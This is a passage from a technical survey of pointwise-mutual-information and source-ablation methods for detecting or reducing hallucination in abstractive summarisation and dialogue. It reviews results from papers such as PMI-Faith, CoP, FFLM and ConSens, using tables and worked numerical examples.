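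The test used 500 XSum summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked the unsupported spans. Two summarisers re-scored them. TransS2S had been trained only on XSum, while BART had also been trained on a large general text collection.

| Tokens in the summary | Mean entropy, TransS2S | Mean entropy, BART |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 3.689 | 2.390 |
| First in an unsupported span | 4.197 | 3.115 |
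| Later in an unsupported span | 3.741 | 2.449 |

These values come from the paper's main text because its appendix appears to swap the two models' names. If the logarithms are natural, BART's uncertainty at the first token of an unsupported span was equivalent to choosing evenly among 23 tokens, compared with 11 for supported text. After the first token, entropy drops almost to the supported level, a pattern that recent models also show. BART's average entropy over all unsupported tokens is 2.54, which implies that only about one in seven of them starts a span, so entropy is of little help in detecting the rest.

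BBC journalists, not models, wrote these 500 summaries. High entropy where a journalist added something means that the summariser had no firm expectation there, which is weaker evidence than high entropy where the summariser itself made something up. The paper also reports only averages, so it does not show how well an entropy threshold would separate unsupported tokens from supported ones.

### Subtracting only above a threshold

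The decoding rule, which scores candidates for the next token y, is

score(y) = log P(y | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − λ · [ H ≥ τ ] · log P(y | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

When the entropy is below the threshold τ, the bracket is 0 and the summariser picks words by their probability given the article, as usual. Above τ, the rule subtracts λ times the log-probability that a separate language model assigns to the word without the article. van der Poel and colleagues call this conditional PMI decoding. "Conditional" here refers to the threshold, not to a question or conversation on which both probabilities are conditioned.

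Using full PMI at every step could replace a word that the summariser has predicted correctly and with confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "England" has a probability of 0.98 after "Bank of" with the article and 0.90 without it, which gives it a PMI of 0.09. A stray word whose probability rises from 0.000001 without the article to 0.0001 with it has a PMI of 4.6, so the stray word would be chosen if words were ranked by PMI. The threshold prevents this because the entropy at such a position is low.

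The weight λ, which was 0.13 for TransS2S, weakens the rule further. If one candidate is a hundred times less likely than another without the article, this weight adds 0.60 to its relative score. It then scores higher overall if its probability with the article is more than 55% of the other's. With λ at 1, the threshold would be 1%.

ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the human-written summary, fell by 3.13% with PMI at every step and by 0.977% with the threshold. Comments left in an online copy of the paper show that van der Poel and colleagues ran PMI at every step only as a preliminary experiment, on TransS2S and the validation data.

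The chosen thresholds only loosely match the entropy finding. For TransS2S, τ was 3.56, which is below the average entropy of supported tokens, so the penalty probably applied to a great many supported tokens. For BART, τ was 3.60, well above the average of 3.115 at the start of unsupported spans, so the penalty probably missed many of the tokens it was meant for.

### Small changes in the summaries

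The baseline is beam search, which here extends the five most probable partial summaries at each step. Two automatic measures of factuality, FACTScore and FactCC, average the outputs of trained checkers.

| Summariser and method | ROUGE-L | FACTScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransS2S, beam search | 0.252 | 0.155 | 0.221 |
| TransS2S, with the rule | 0.249 | 0.167 | 0.193 |
| BART, beam search | 0.372 | 0.126 | 0.232 |
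| BART, with the rule | 0.372 | 0.128 | 0.227 |

The two factuality measures show effects in opposite directions, and no human judged the new summaries. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its checker was trained on XSum, while FactCC's was trained on CNN/Daily Mail. That is a fair reason, but FACTScore also rates TransS2S above the pre-trained BART, whereas earlier work they cite found that pre-training makes summaries more faithful.

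They also re-scored the 500 annotated summaries under the new rule.

| Tokens | TransS2S, mean log-probability | Change under the rule | BART, mean log-probability | Change under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | −3.58 | −0.35 | −2.15 | −0.07 |
| First unsupported | −5.62 | −0.55 | −3.48 | −0.13 |
| Later unsupported | −5.01 | −0.50 | −2.35 | −0.07 |

Subtracting a negative logarithm can only raise a score, so these falls must come from rescaling the scores into probabilities, a step the paper does not describe. The first unsupported tokens fell the most, as intended, but most of the gap between them and supported tokens existed before any subtraction. For TransS2S, the gap was 2.04 with the article's probabilities alone and 2.24 under the rule. For BART, it was 1.33 and 1.39. The authors had also tuned λ and τ on these same 500 summaries, partly to make the first unsupported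 tokens less probable.

Ranks moved the same way. When all the tokens in the vocabulary are sorted by score, the first unsupported tokens fell by an average of 1,272 places for TransS2S and 552 for BART, compared with 987 and 275 for supported tokens. Their average ranks were already beyond 13,000, far too low for a five-candidate search to consider, so these shifts are of little use in predicting which words a summary would contain.

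In one published example, a driver who had been drinking killed a motorcyclist. BART's summary changed from "a man" jailed for dangerous driving to "a drink-driver", which is closer to the article. TransS2S's summary changed from saying the driver caused "the death of a man" to saying the crash "killed a couple". The published extract mentions a couple only in the phrase "couple of pints", which the driver admitted to. If that phrase prompted the mistake, favouring words that depend on the article made it more likely.

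### An entity's probability before and after the source

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) used the two probabilities separately instead of subtracting one from the other. They examined entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, to determine whether the article supports an entity and whether the entity is factually correct.

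Cao and colleagues compute a prior probability for each entity without the article and a posterior probability with it. Both come from masked language models, which are given the summary with the entity blanked out and predict what fills the gap. The models can therefore use the words after the entity as well as those before it, which makes them somewhat less uncertain about how the sentence continues. If an entity has several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs. The prior comes from BART as originally trained, and the posterior comes from a BART model that Cao and colleagues trained to fill such gaps in XSum summaries given the article. The difference between the two probabilities therefore reflects this extra training as well as the article.

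To test the idea, annotators labelled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries that BART had written for XSum articles.

| Label | Share of entities |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and not true | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 1.9% |

About half of the entities that BART added from outside the article were true. Where one article had "Mr Juncker", the summary correctly wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Another summary said the siege of a Sydney café took place at "the Waverley cafe", but it was at the Lindt Cafe. An entity also counted as not true if the annotators could find nothing online to prove or disprove it.

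This differs greatly from the finding of Maynez and colleagues that over 90% of added details were wrong. The two counts are hard to compare, because one covers single entities from BART and the other covers longer spans from several models. It is also unclear exactly what counts as "unsupported". One summary said that Keira Knightley's wedding took place in France, and the annotators labelled the country as unsupported because the article mentioned only Mazan, in Provence.

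Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, likewise found many true entities that were missing from the source. They traced these entities by linking them to an external knowledge base, which gives a reader somewhere to check the fact, unlike a high probability from the model.

### What the ratio discards

PMI keeps only the ratio of the two probabilities. The following values are invented.

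| Entity in a summary | Without the source | With the source | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up date | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A country the model already knows | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A wrong name that suits the topic | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.10 |
| A name from the article | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

The made-up date and the country have the same PMI, as do the two names, but the two probability columns distinguish the entities in each pair. Cao and colleagues found that untrue entities tend to have low values for both probabilities. In the 2021 version of their paper, the average posterior was 0.763 for supported entities, 0.599 for unsupported but true ones and 0.133 for untrue ones.

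Their nearest-neighbour classifier places each labelled entity on a plane, with the prior on one axis and the posterior on the other, and gives a new entity the majority label of the 30 closest. A third feature records whether the entity's words occur in the article. One classifier predicts whether an entity is supported and another whether it is true. Both exclude the 55 misused entities, the kind of error a test of dependence is most likely to miss. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two classes and multiplied by 100.

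| Method | Is it supported? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the article | 91.73 | 74.19 |
| Absent from the article, and prior larger than posterior | 54.99 | 57.80 |
| Trained checker, fine-tuned on the same labels | 81.71 | 75.07 |
| Nearest neighbours, all three features | 91.73 | 81.82 |
| The same without word overlap | 74.83 | 77.18 |
| The same without the prior | 91.32 | 80.12 |
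| The same without the posterior | 91.12 | 70.30 |

The method that checks which probability is larger adapts Filippova's score, and it does badly at both tasks. An entity whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.03 passes, just like one whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.90. The size of the posterior appears to matter most for judging whether an entity is true. The posterior alone reaches an AUC of 0.91 for separating true from untrue entities, against 0.62 for the prior, and dropping the prior from the classifier lowers F1 by less than two points. Cao and colleagues did not test a classifier that used only the ratio, so their results do not measure exactly how much worse it would do.

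The full classifier detects unsupported text only as well as a check of whether the entity's words appear in the article, and it does 17 points worse without that check. The posterior is high both for supported entities and for many that are unsupported but true, so it cannot separate them well. In a three-way test, 61% of the entities that the classifier labelled unsupported but true were labelled correctly, and it found 56% of the untrue ones.

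Memorized training data explains part of this overlap. Cao and colleagues trained a second gap-filling model on CNN/Daily Mail and compared its posteriors with those of the XSum model. Many entities that were true but absent from the source had a high posterior under the XSum model and a very low one under the other, although both models were given the same article. Where the difference was large, the entity appeared on average 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples and 0.77 times in the ten most similar from CNN/Daily Mail. A scorer fine-tuned on related articles can therefore give a fact a higher probability when the source only mentions the subject, and this increase will look like support from the source.

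### Comparing against the topic

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, tried to counter topic priming by revealing the topic to the model that does not see the article. With k for a few words that indicate the topic, their score is

score(y) = log P(y | x, k, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − λ · [ H > τ ] · log P(y | k, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

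The threshold works as before. The topic prompt k consists of three keywords, which a program extracts from the article, and the phrase "that is to say", which did best among 18 phrases.

Ordinary PMI splits into two parts when k comes from the source. Leaving out the earlier tokens,

log ( P(y | x) / P(y) ) = log ( P(y | k) / P(y) ) + log ( P(y | x) / P(y | k) )

The first term on the right measures the topic's contribution, and the second measures what the rest of the source adds. In the clinic example, a mention of hospital wards raised the probability of the invented "forty beds" from 0.01 to 0.03, for a PMI of 1.10. If the keywords alone also raise it to 0.03, the second term is 0 and the false sign of support disappears. CoCo's masking can have a similar effect because it leaves part of the article visible.

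In an example from Chae and colleagues, the Scottish Chambers of Commerce expects many businesses to have "a successful 2017". The earlier entropy-triggered rule produced a summary in which the organisation "issued a warning" about the economy. Chae and colleagues attribute this to how often "warning" occurs in economic news. Without information about the topic, a language model assigns the word a fairly low probability, so the penalty is weak. Given the keywords "Economy, Businesses, GDP", the model assigns "warning" a higher probability, and the penalty grows. The new summary reported that the organisation expected a "successful" year.

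Over 11,333 XSum articles, the average effect with BART was small. AlignScore, a trained checker, rates faithfulness to the article from 0 to 100.

| Method | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 60.02 | 35.90 |
| PMI at every step | 60.06 | 35.88 |
| Entropy-triggered PMI | 60.09 | 35.90 |
| Topic baseline at every step | 60.57 | 35.76 |
| Topic baseline, entropy-triggered | 60.78 | 35.81 |

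The gain of 0.69 over entropy-triggered PMI is statistically significant, but Chae and colleagues call the improvements modest. With PEGASUS, another summariser, the gain was 0.09. Entropy-triggered PMI barely differs from beam search here, and applying PMI at every step hardly lowered ROUGE-L, unlike in the preliminary run on TransS2S. The reason may be the small weight λ, which can change few choices. Chae and colleagues took their BART settings from van der Poel and colleagues and give λ as 0.0656, but the 2022 paper prints 0.656, apparently by mistake.

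It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the topic. When random words from the article replaced the keywords, AlignScore was still 60.47, so more than half of the gain remained. The summariser also receives the prompt, so some of the gain may come from repeating parts of the article.

A detector's scores would depend heavily on the choice of keywords. If they included "Lyon", the probability of "Lyon" without the article might rise from 0.02 to 0.40, and its score would fall from 3.40 to 0.41 even though the article supports it. Keywords that miss the topic cause the opposite problem. For an article about a football manager's search for a striker, the program extracted "bia, falkirk, bi" from the names of a player and a club. These words don't suggest transfers, so the penalty on "January" was too weak, and the summary included a "January transfer window" that the article did not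 mention as the time of the search. Chae and colleagues manually checked 500 summaries and attributed errors in 120 of them to keywords that did not capture the topic.

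## 2023: Pointwise mutual information for dialogue and combined scores for summaries

A summary is generated from the article alone, but a reply in a conversation is generated from both a source document and the conversation so far, so the second pass could leave out either or both. Nandwani and colleagues at IBM Research remove only the document. Their metric, PMI-Faith, is the conditional PMI of a reply r and a document d given the conversation h, which stays in the input for both passes.

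They count a reply as faithful if it follows logically from the document and the conversation together. Most earlier metrics compared the reply with the document alone, which fails for replies such as "Yes, of course". In another of their examples, the document describes *Home Alone* as a 1990 American comedy film, the user asks its genre, and the reply is "it is a comedy". The strongest earlier metric, Q², generates questions from a reply and checks whether the reply and the document give the same answers. Here it generated "What is it called?" and took "a comedy" from the reply and "home alone" from the document. The answers differed, so Q² rejected a supported reply.

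Keeping the conversation also changes which words seem to come from the document. If the user has just named the film, the model can predict the title without the document, so the title's PMI will be low. Without the conversation, the title would appear to come from the document. The drawback is that a fact in the document also gets a low score if someone has already mentioned it in the conversation.

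### The test on BEGIN

BEGIN contains 11,059 replies that the models GPT-2, T5 and DoHA wrote for conversations with an accompanying document. Annotators labelled each reply as fully attributable to the document, not fully attributable, or generic. Only 23.3% were fully attributable. Nandwani and colleagues treated these as faithful and combined the other two groups. For each metric, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on the development data and applied it to the test data. Precision and recall below are for detecting faithful replies.

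| Metric | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the document | 0.401 | 0.785 | 0.531 | 0.804 |
| FaithCritic, a trained checker | 0.684 | 0.492 | 0.573 | 0.712 |
| Q² | 0.517 | 0.744 | 0.610 | 0.795 |
| PMI without the conversation | 0.592 | 0.704 | 0.643 | 0.861 |
| PMI-Faith | 0.607 | 0.818 | 0.697 | 0.907 |

PMI did better than the earlier metrics even without the conversation, and adding the conversation raised F1 by another 0.054. The gain was largest on CMU-DoG, one of BEGIN's three collections of conversations, where F1 rose from 0.539 to 0.663.

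These figures imply that PMI-Faith, used to detect unsupported replies, flags about 84% of the replies that are not fully attributable and wrongly flags 18% of those that are. About 94% of its flags are correct, compared with 77% if it flagged every reply.

FaithCritic's overall accuracy was almost the same as PMI-Faith's, at 0.829 against 0.834, but its results varied greatly between collections. It was trained on an adapted version of Wizard of Wikipedia, and on the Wizard of Wikipedia part of BEGIN it had the higher F1, 0.794 against 0.771. On TopicalChat its F1 was only 0.039, against 0.584 for PMI-Faith. A method that needs no labels, such as PMI-Faith, has an advantage when the text differs from a trained checker's training data.

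The best threshold was well above zero. Nandwani and colleagues report in an appendix that scores on the development data ranged from −2.07 to 4.33. They give the threshold on a rescaled version, which works out at about 1.35 on the original scale. (These values look like averages per token, although the formula gives a sum, because a reply copied from the document should have a total far above 4.33.) Topic priming could explain part of the high threshold, since a document on the right subject also makes many unsupported words more probable. The threshold also depends on the mix of replies, and with so few faithful ones in this data, a strict threshold helps F1. Neither 1.35 nor zero is therefore necessarily the right threshold for other data.

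The generic replies make the result harder to interpret. A bland reply has a PMI close to zero, which is why Li and colleagues had used mutual information to discourage such replies. BEGIN counts them as unfaithful, so ranking them low counts in PMI-Faith's favor. But a reply that asserts nothing contains no unsupported claim, so flagging it would often be a false alarm in practice. Nandwani and colleagues do not report an AUC that excludes the generic replies.

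Like the original test of CoCo, they also leave out a baseline that uses only the first pass, with nothing subtracted. PMI-Faith clearly works on BEGIN, but the test does not show how much of its success comes from the second pass.

Because the choice of scorer made little difference to F1, Nandwani and colleagues used a small model, BLOOM-560m, for the rest of their experiments.

### Choosing words by PMI

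Nandwani and colleagues also used PMI to write replies. Their method, PMI-Decode, gives each candidate v for the next token the score

score(v) = (1 − α) · log P(v | d, h, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) + α · PMI(v; d | h, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

Writing out the PMI reduces the objective to the log-probability with the document minus α times the log-probability without it. Li and colleagues' objective has the same form, with the user's message in place of the document. The method considers only the most probable tokens, whose probabilities add up to a chosen share p.

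Six annotators judged replies to 100 conversations from two collections. The share of replies they rated faithful rose from 52% to 60% in one collection and from 69% to 80% in the other. The share with good grammar fell from 96% to 92% and 93%.

Without these restraints (α = 1 and p = 1), the method picks the token with the highest PMI from the whole vocabulary and produces nonsense. One reply began "Cheyne Lauren sisters Vel Lauren wear Ralph indo Austrian". A text with high PMI may not be sensible, let alone correct, because the document can make a token much more probable even when that token is a terrible choice, as with the stray word after "Bank of".

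However, these garbled replies averaged only 0.34 on PMI-Faith's rescaled range, against 0.52 for ordinary replies. This is probably because a fine-tuned BART model chose the words and BLOOM-560m scored them, so words that appeared to depend on the document under BART's predictions did not under BLOOM's. This is one reason to use a separate scorer.

### Adding the summary to the input

CoP, the summary metric by She and colleagues, keeps the article in both passes and adds a copy of the summary to the input of the second. For an article x and a summary y of m tokens, the score is

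CoP = (1/m) · Σₜ ( log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | y, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The y in the second term is the full copy. In this prefix comparison, the copy should raise the probability of unsupported words the most, giving them the most negative scores.

The clinic example shows how this differs from PMI. The probabilities in the third column are again invented. "New" is the plausible but unsupported word discussed earlier.

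| Word in the answer | With source | Without source | With source and copy | PMI | Prefix comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" (supported) | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.40 | −0.49 |
| "France" (supported) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 |
| "forty beds" (baseless) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0 | −4.55 |
| "new" (baseless) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.34 |
| "Nice" (contradiction) | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.90 | −1.61 | −6.11 |

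The prefix comparison clearly separates "France" from a baseless addition, while PMI barely does. But it ranks the unsupported "new" above the supported "Lyon", as perplexity does. The two scores are closely related. If the model copied perfectly, every probability in the second pass would be 1, its logarithm would be 0, and CoP would equal BARTScore, which is minus the logarithm of the perplexity. CoP never removes the source, so it cannot show whether a word was probable because of the source or because of the model's memory.

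In practice, copying is imperfect, and the second pass does improve detection. To test this, She and colleagues used about 2,000 XSum summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked the unsupported words. With BART as the scorer, the first pass alone found these words with an average F1 of 58.9, and CoP reached 63.5. The gain depends on the scorer. On QAGS-CNN/DM, the second pass raised the Pearson correlation with human ratings by less than two points for BART, but from 56.0 to 66.0 for BRIO (another summariser) and from 43.8 to 69.3 for T5.

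CoP can also use labelled data without retraining the model. She et al. trained only a short sequence of numerical vectors, placed around the copy of the summary. F1 over all the marked words rose from 63.7 to 66.6 with 300 labelled summaries, and to 69.6 with 1,200.

### Three comparisons in one score

In *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023) combined three comparisons into a score called FFLM: the prefix comparison, the plain comparison (in which the second pass has no source), and one that swaps the roles of summary and article. The scorer is LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, a general language model with no extra training on summaries. They prompt it for a summary by putting "TL;DR" between the article and the text to score.

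For an article x of n tokens and a summary y of m tokens, and leaving out the earlier tokens, the three parts are

plain = (1/m) · Σₜ w(yₜ) · ( log P(yₜ | x) − log P(yₜ) )

reverse = (1/n) · Σₜ w(xₜ) · ( log P(xₜ | y) − log P(xₜ) )

prefix = (1/m) · Σₜ w(yₜ) · ( log P(yₜ | x) − log P(yₜ | y, x) )

and the final score is

FFLM = α · plain + β · reverse + δ · prefix

where α, β and δ add up to 1. For predicting human ratings, Jia and colleagues set them to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. For classifying summaries as consistent or inconsistent, they tuned them on validation data.

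Without the weights w, the plain comparison is the likelihood gap. The reverse comparison measures how much the summary helps to predict the article, on the reasoning that a faithful summary should support what the article reports. PMI is symmetric, so with consistent probabilities and no weights, the two sums would be identical before division by m and n. In practice, the rank correlation between the two comparisons on QAGS-CNN/DM was only 35.8, where 100 is perfect agreement. The weights and the different divisors account for some of the disagreement, and the rest presumably reflects inconsistencies in the model's probabilities.

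Jia and colleagues want improbable tokens to count for more, because earlier work had linked them to unfaithful content, but their token weights favour probable ones. Taking logarithms does serve their aim, since a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 then counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.09. But the weight w is e to the power p, where p is the token's probability in the pass with the other text in view. The weight therefore rises from 1 for a token with almost no probability to 2.72 for a certain one. In the clinic example, "Lyon" would get a weight of 1.82 and "forty beds" 1.01.

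Despite this, FFLM beat the ChatGPT of early 2023 at classifying summaries on five of six datasets. Increasing the scoring model's size from 3 to 7 billion parameters improved agreement with human ratings on all five rating datasets, but increasing it to 13 billion did not consistently improve agreement further.

### The plain comparison alone

Jia and colleagues also tested each part of FFLM separately. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, so it doesn't require a straight-line relationship. FRANK, like QAGS, has one set of summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and one from XSum.

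| Score | FRANK-CNN/DM | QAGS-CNN/DM | SummEval | FRANK-XSUM | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.4 | 7.5 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| Reverse | 36.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Prefix | 54.6 | 67.9 | 46.3 | 23.3 | 18.0 |
| Plain and prefix | 54.2 | 60.2 | 45.1 | 26.5 | 28.6 |
| All three (FFLM) | 56.0 | 65.3 | 46.9 | 25.3 | 27.1 |

On QAGS-CNN/DM, the prefix comparison had a correlation of 67.9, while the plain comparison had 7.5, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 235 summaries. This is the most direct test so far of the idea behind PMI-Faith on summaries, and the idea fails almost completely on this dataset. Most of FFLM's success on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries comes from the prefix comparison, which keeps the source in both passes.

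On XSum, by contrast, the plain comparison was about as good as the prefix comparison, and the two together did better than either alone. For classifying XSum summaries as consistent or inconsistent, the plain comparison had a balanced accuracy of 60.5% and the prefix comparison 53.5%, where 50% is chance. Neither result is good, but the plain comparison evidently detects something that the prefix comparison misses.

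FRANK's annotators sorted errors into three groups: wrong facts about who did what, faulty links between statements, and content that a reader cannot verify from the article. The last group consists of out-of-article errors and sentences too ungrammatical to check. Jia and colleagues mixed summaries containing each type of error with faithful ones and measured how well each comparison ranked them. The plain comparison did relatively well on the unverifiable group in both halves of FRANK. The prefix comparison did best on the other two groups and was the strongest of the three comparisons overall. The samples were small, with 50 summaries per type from CNN/Daily Mail and 10 from XSum, but the result fits the earlier point that a test of dependence catches material from outside the article better than errors built from the article's own names and events.

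### Why one dataset gives 7.5 and 49.5

The weak result is surprising because CoCo, another with-and-without comparison, had succeeded on the same summaries. Its Spearman correlation on QAGS-CNN/DM was 49.5 when Xie and colleagues masked the whole article, and 61.9 in a later run by Jia and colleagues. PMI-Faith, whose formula is closer to the plain comparison, also did well on dialogue.

| | Plain part of FFLM | CoCo, whole article masked | PMI-Faith |
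|---|---|---|---|
| Text | news summaries | the same summaries | replies in conversations |
| Scorer | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | BART, fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail | BLOOM, 560 million parameters |
| Tokens counted | all | key tokens such as nouns and verbs | all |
| Difference taken between | logarithms, with weights | probabilities | logarithms |
| Spearman correlation | 7.5 | 49.5 | 59.7 |

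The PMI-Faith figure comes from BEGIN, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures. No published experiment varies these features one at a time, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

CoCo's filter for key tokens is a possible explanation, since function words in a long summary could outweigh the few words that carry the facts, but a score can do well on QAGS-CNN/DM without one. Like PMI-Faith, BARTScore has no filter. It counts every token and had a correlation of 61.3 on that dataset in Jia and colleagues' comparison.

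The fine-tuned scorer seems unlikely to explain the gap by itself. When Jia and colleagues replaced fine-tuned BART with LLaMA in CoP, the correlation on this dataset rose slightly, from 65.3 to 67.6. The same change raised the correlation for HaRiM, an earlier metric by Son and colleagues that uses the probabilities with and without the article, from 58.2 to 60.0. FFLM's token weights don't look important either, since the prefix comparison scored 67.9 with them and CoP, which is the same comparison without them, scored 67.6.

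A more promising explanation is that when the mask covers the whole article, the probabilities in CoCo's second pass may be close to zero, as Xie and colleagues noted. The score would then depend mainly on the probability given the article, as BARTScore does. The correlations of 61.9 and 61.3 in Jia and colleagues' runs are consistent with this explanation, though the two scores could still rank the summaries differently.

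HaRiM supports the same conclusion. If p is a token's probability with the article and q its probability without it, HaRiM averages (1 − p) · (1 − p + q) over all tokens, and lower values are better. When q is small, this is close to (1 − p)², which again depends only on the probability with the article. HaRiM used the same scorer as the plain comparison and also counted every token, but its correlation was 60.0, compared with 7.5 for the plain comparison.

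Using logarithms gives the second pass, without the article, much more influence. For example, two supported words might both have a probability of 0.9 with the article, but 0.5 and 0.0001 without it. Their PMIs would be 0.59 and 9.10, while the differences between the plain probabilities would be 0.40 and 0.90. A summary full of rare names would therefore get a much higher mean PMI than an equally faithful one in ordinary words. Among summaries that mostly follow their articles, such differences in vocabulary could easily hide the effect of a few errors.

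When Jia and colleagues tested FFLM without logarithms, its correlation on QAGS-CNN/DM fell from 65.3 to 60.3. This drop does not rule out the explanation, because they changed the combined score, half of which is the prefix comparison, and did not test the plain comparison alone. An easy test would be to run the plain comparison on the same 235 summaries, using differences of probabilities instead of logarithms.

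None of this explains why PMI-Faith succeeded, since it uses logarithms too. Length may be part of the reason. Replies average 18 to 20 words in three dialogue collections that Nandwani and colleagues used for PMI-Decode, and BEGIN's replies are probably similar, whereas CNN/Daily Mail summaries usually run to several sentences. In a longer text, the earlier words reveal more about the source, so the pass without the source lacks less information. But the correlations in Jia and colleagues' tests don't follow length closely. The plain comparison had a correlation of 26.4 on the multi-sentence summaries in FRANK and about 20 on the single sentences from XSum. Length also can't explain CoCo's advantage, because CoCo scored the same summaries.

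The missing conversation is a weaker explanation. A summary has no preceding question, so the second pass starts without any context. But PMI without the conversation had almost the same limitation on BEGIN, and its Spearman correlation was still 52.8.

The two tests also measure different things. More than three-quarters of the replies in BEGIN were generic or not fully attributable, and many of them may have made little use of the document. In one of Nandwani and colleagues' examples, the document is about a television series on the quarterback Tom Brady, and the reply guesses that "he has been coaching forever". Such a reply differs from one that restates the document mostly in how much it depends on the document, which PMI measures. In QAGS-CNN/DM, nearly every summary depends heavily on its article, and the raters judged whether it got the details right. If this is the main reason the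 results differ, PMI-Faith should do much worse on replies that use the document but misstate part of it. BEGIN's published results do not report those replies separately.

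## Early 2025: Testing whether the score reacts to the right passage

Most of the tests so far compared scores across different texts, so vocabulary and length could affect the results as well as support from the source. Another design keeps the answer fixed and changes the source. If a score measures dependence on the source, it should fall when a tester deletes the passage the answer came from. Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) ran two such tests in *CONSENS*, and a third that compared different answers. Their metric, ConSens, rates how much an answer depends on the text supplied with the question.

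### From perplexity to a score between −1 and 1

ConSens uses the answer's perplexity without the source, P_E (E for "empty"), and its perplexity with the source, P_C (C for "context"). The logarithm of their ratio is r = log(P_E / P_C), which is positive if the source makes the answer more predictable. An S-shaped function then squeezes r into the range from −1 to 1:

ConSens = 2 / (1 + e^(−r)) − 1

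Since e^(−r) is just P_C / P_E, the formula simplifies to

ConSens = (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C)

If the source halves the perplexity, the score is 0.33. A tenfold reduction gives 0.82 and a hundredfold reduction 0.98, so larger reductions barely raise the score. Vankov and colleagues warn that a document with twice the score of another does not have twice the effect. This saturation distorts averages but not the AUC, because the S-shaped function preserves the order of the scores.

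Like CoCo, ConSens ignores function words such as "the" and "and". It also ignores any word that appears in the question, because the question makes such words likely with or without the source. An answer containing only ignored words therefore has no score. If the question contains a false detail, ConSens does not check the words in the answer that repeat it.

### The David Baker example

Vankov and colleagues illustrate the metric with the question "What is David Baker known for?" and the answer "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist". Three words remain after filtering. The table gives each word's perplexity, which for a single word is 1 divided by its probability. The last two columns are recalculated from these values.

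| Source document | "biochemist" | "computational" | "biologist" | Published score | Printed formula | Averaging logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,814 | 7,117 | 1.61 | – | – | – |
| Baker is a scientist who designs proteins | 264 | 294 | 1.72 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| A nonsense sentence | 3,099 | 14,517 | 2.01 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Baker is an English footballer | 234,191 | 61,734 | 1.63 | −0.94 | −0.92 | −0.77 |

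The protein document gets a high score, although it never calls Baker a biochemist or a computational biologist. It mentions methods for designing proteins and predicting their structures, so both descriptions are reasonable guesses. As with Filippova's Yugoslav footballer, the score can be as high for an inference as for an explicit statement.

The nonsense sentence has nothing to do with the answer, so its score should be 0. But adding it halved the probability of "computational" and made "biochemist" about 50% more likely. Evidently, even unrelated text can shift the probabilities of rare words.

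### Why ConSens is not the likelihood gap

The last two columns differ because there are two ways to average. Standard perplexity averages logarithms, which makes it the geometric mean of 1/p. The formula that Vankov and colleagues print takes the ordinary mean instead:

P = (1/N) · Σ 1/pₜ

For the David Baker answer, this mean is 3,977.7 without a source and 186.5 with the protein document. The score is therefore (3,977.7 − 186.5) / (3,977.7 + 186.5) = 0.91, as published. Averaging logarithms would give 0.76. Neither method exactly reproduces the other published scores. The printed formula comes closer for the footballer, but averaging logarithms comes closer for the nonsense sentence. The program may differ slightly from the printed formula.

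With standard perplexity, r would equal the likelihood gap over the counted words. Bouke describes ConSens this way, as the mean gap over an answer, but the printed formula does not match that description. Bouke adds that his answer-level scores are not a reproduction of ConSens, because they omit its word filter.

The least probable word dominates an ordinary mean of 1/p. "Biologist" contributes only 1.61 to a total of 11,933 in the pass without a source, so it hardly affects the score. For the same reason, the filter matters less than it would with logarithms. If the answer had three more words, each with a perplexity of 2 in both passes, the score from the protein document would still be 0.91, but the version with logarithms would fall from 0.76 to 0.46.

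The invented probabilities from the clinic example show what this means for errors. Each row treats two of the entries as a complete answer.

| Counted words | ConSens, printed formula | ConSens, averaging logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" (supported) and "forty beds" (baseless) | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| "Lyon" and "new" (baseless but plausible) | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| "Lyon" and "Nice" (contradiction) | −0.54 | 0.42 |

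"Forty beds" has a probability of 0.01 in both passes, so it adds 100 to both totals and far outweighs the improvement in "Lyon". The contradiction has even more influence, because the source makes an improbable word even less probable. The printed formula is therefore good at exposing a single surprising error in an otherwise supported answer, whereas the likelihood gap tends to average such an error away. But the formula barely responds to "new", the kind of plausible addition that the second pass is supposed to catch. It would also penalise a supported word that has a low probability even with the source, such as an unusual technical term. Vankov and colleagues do not compare the two averages on their test data.

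### Answers written with and without a page

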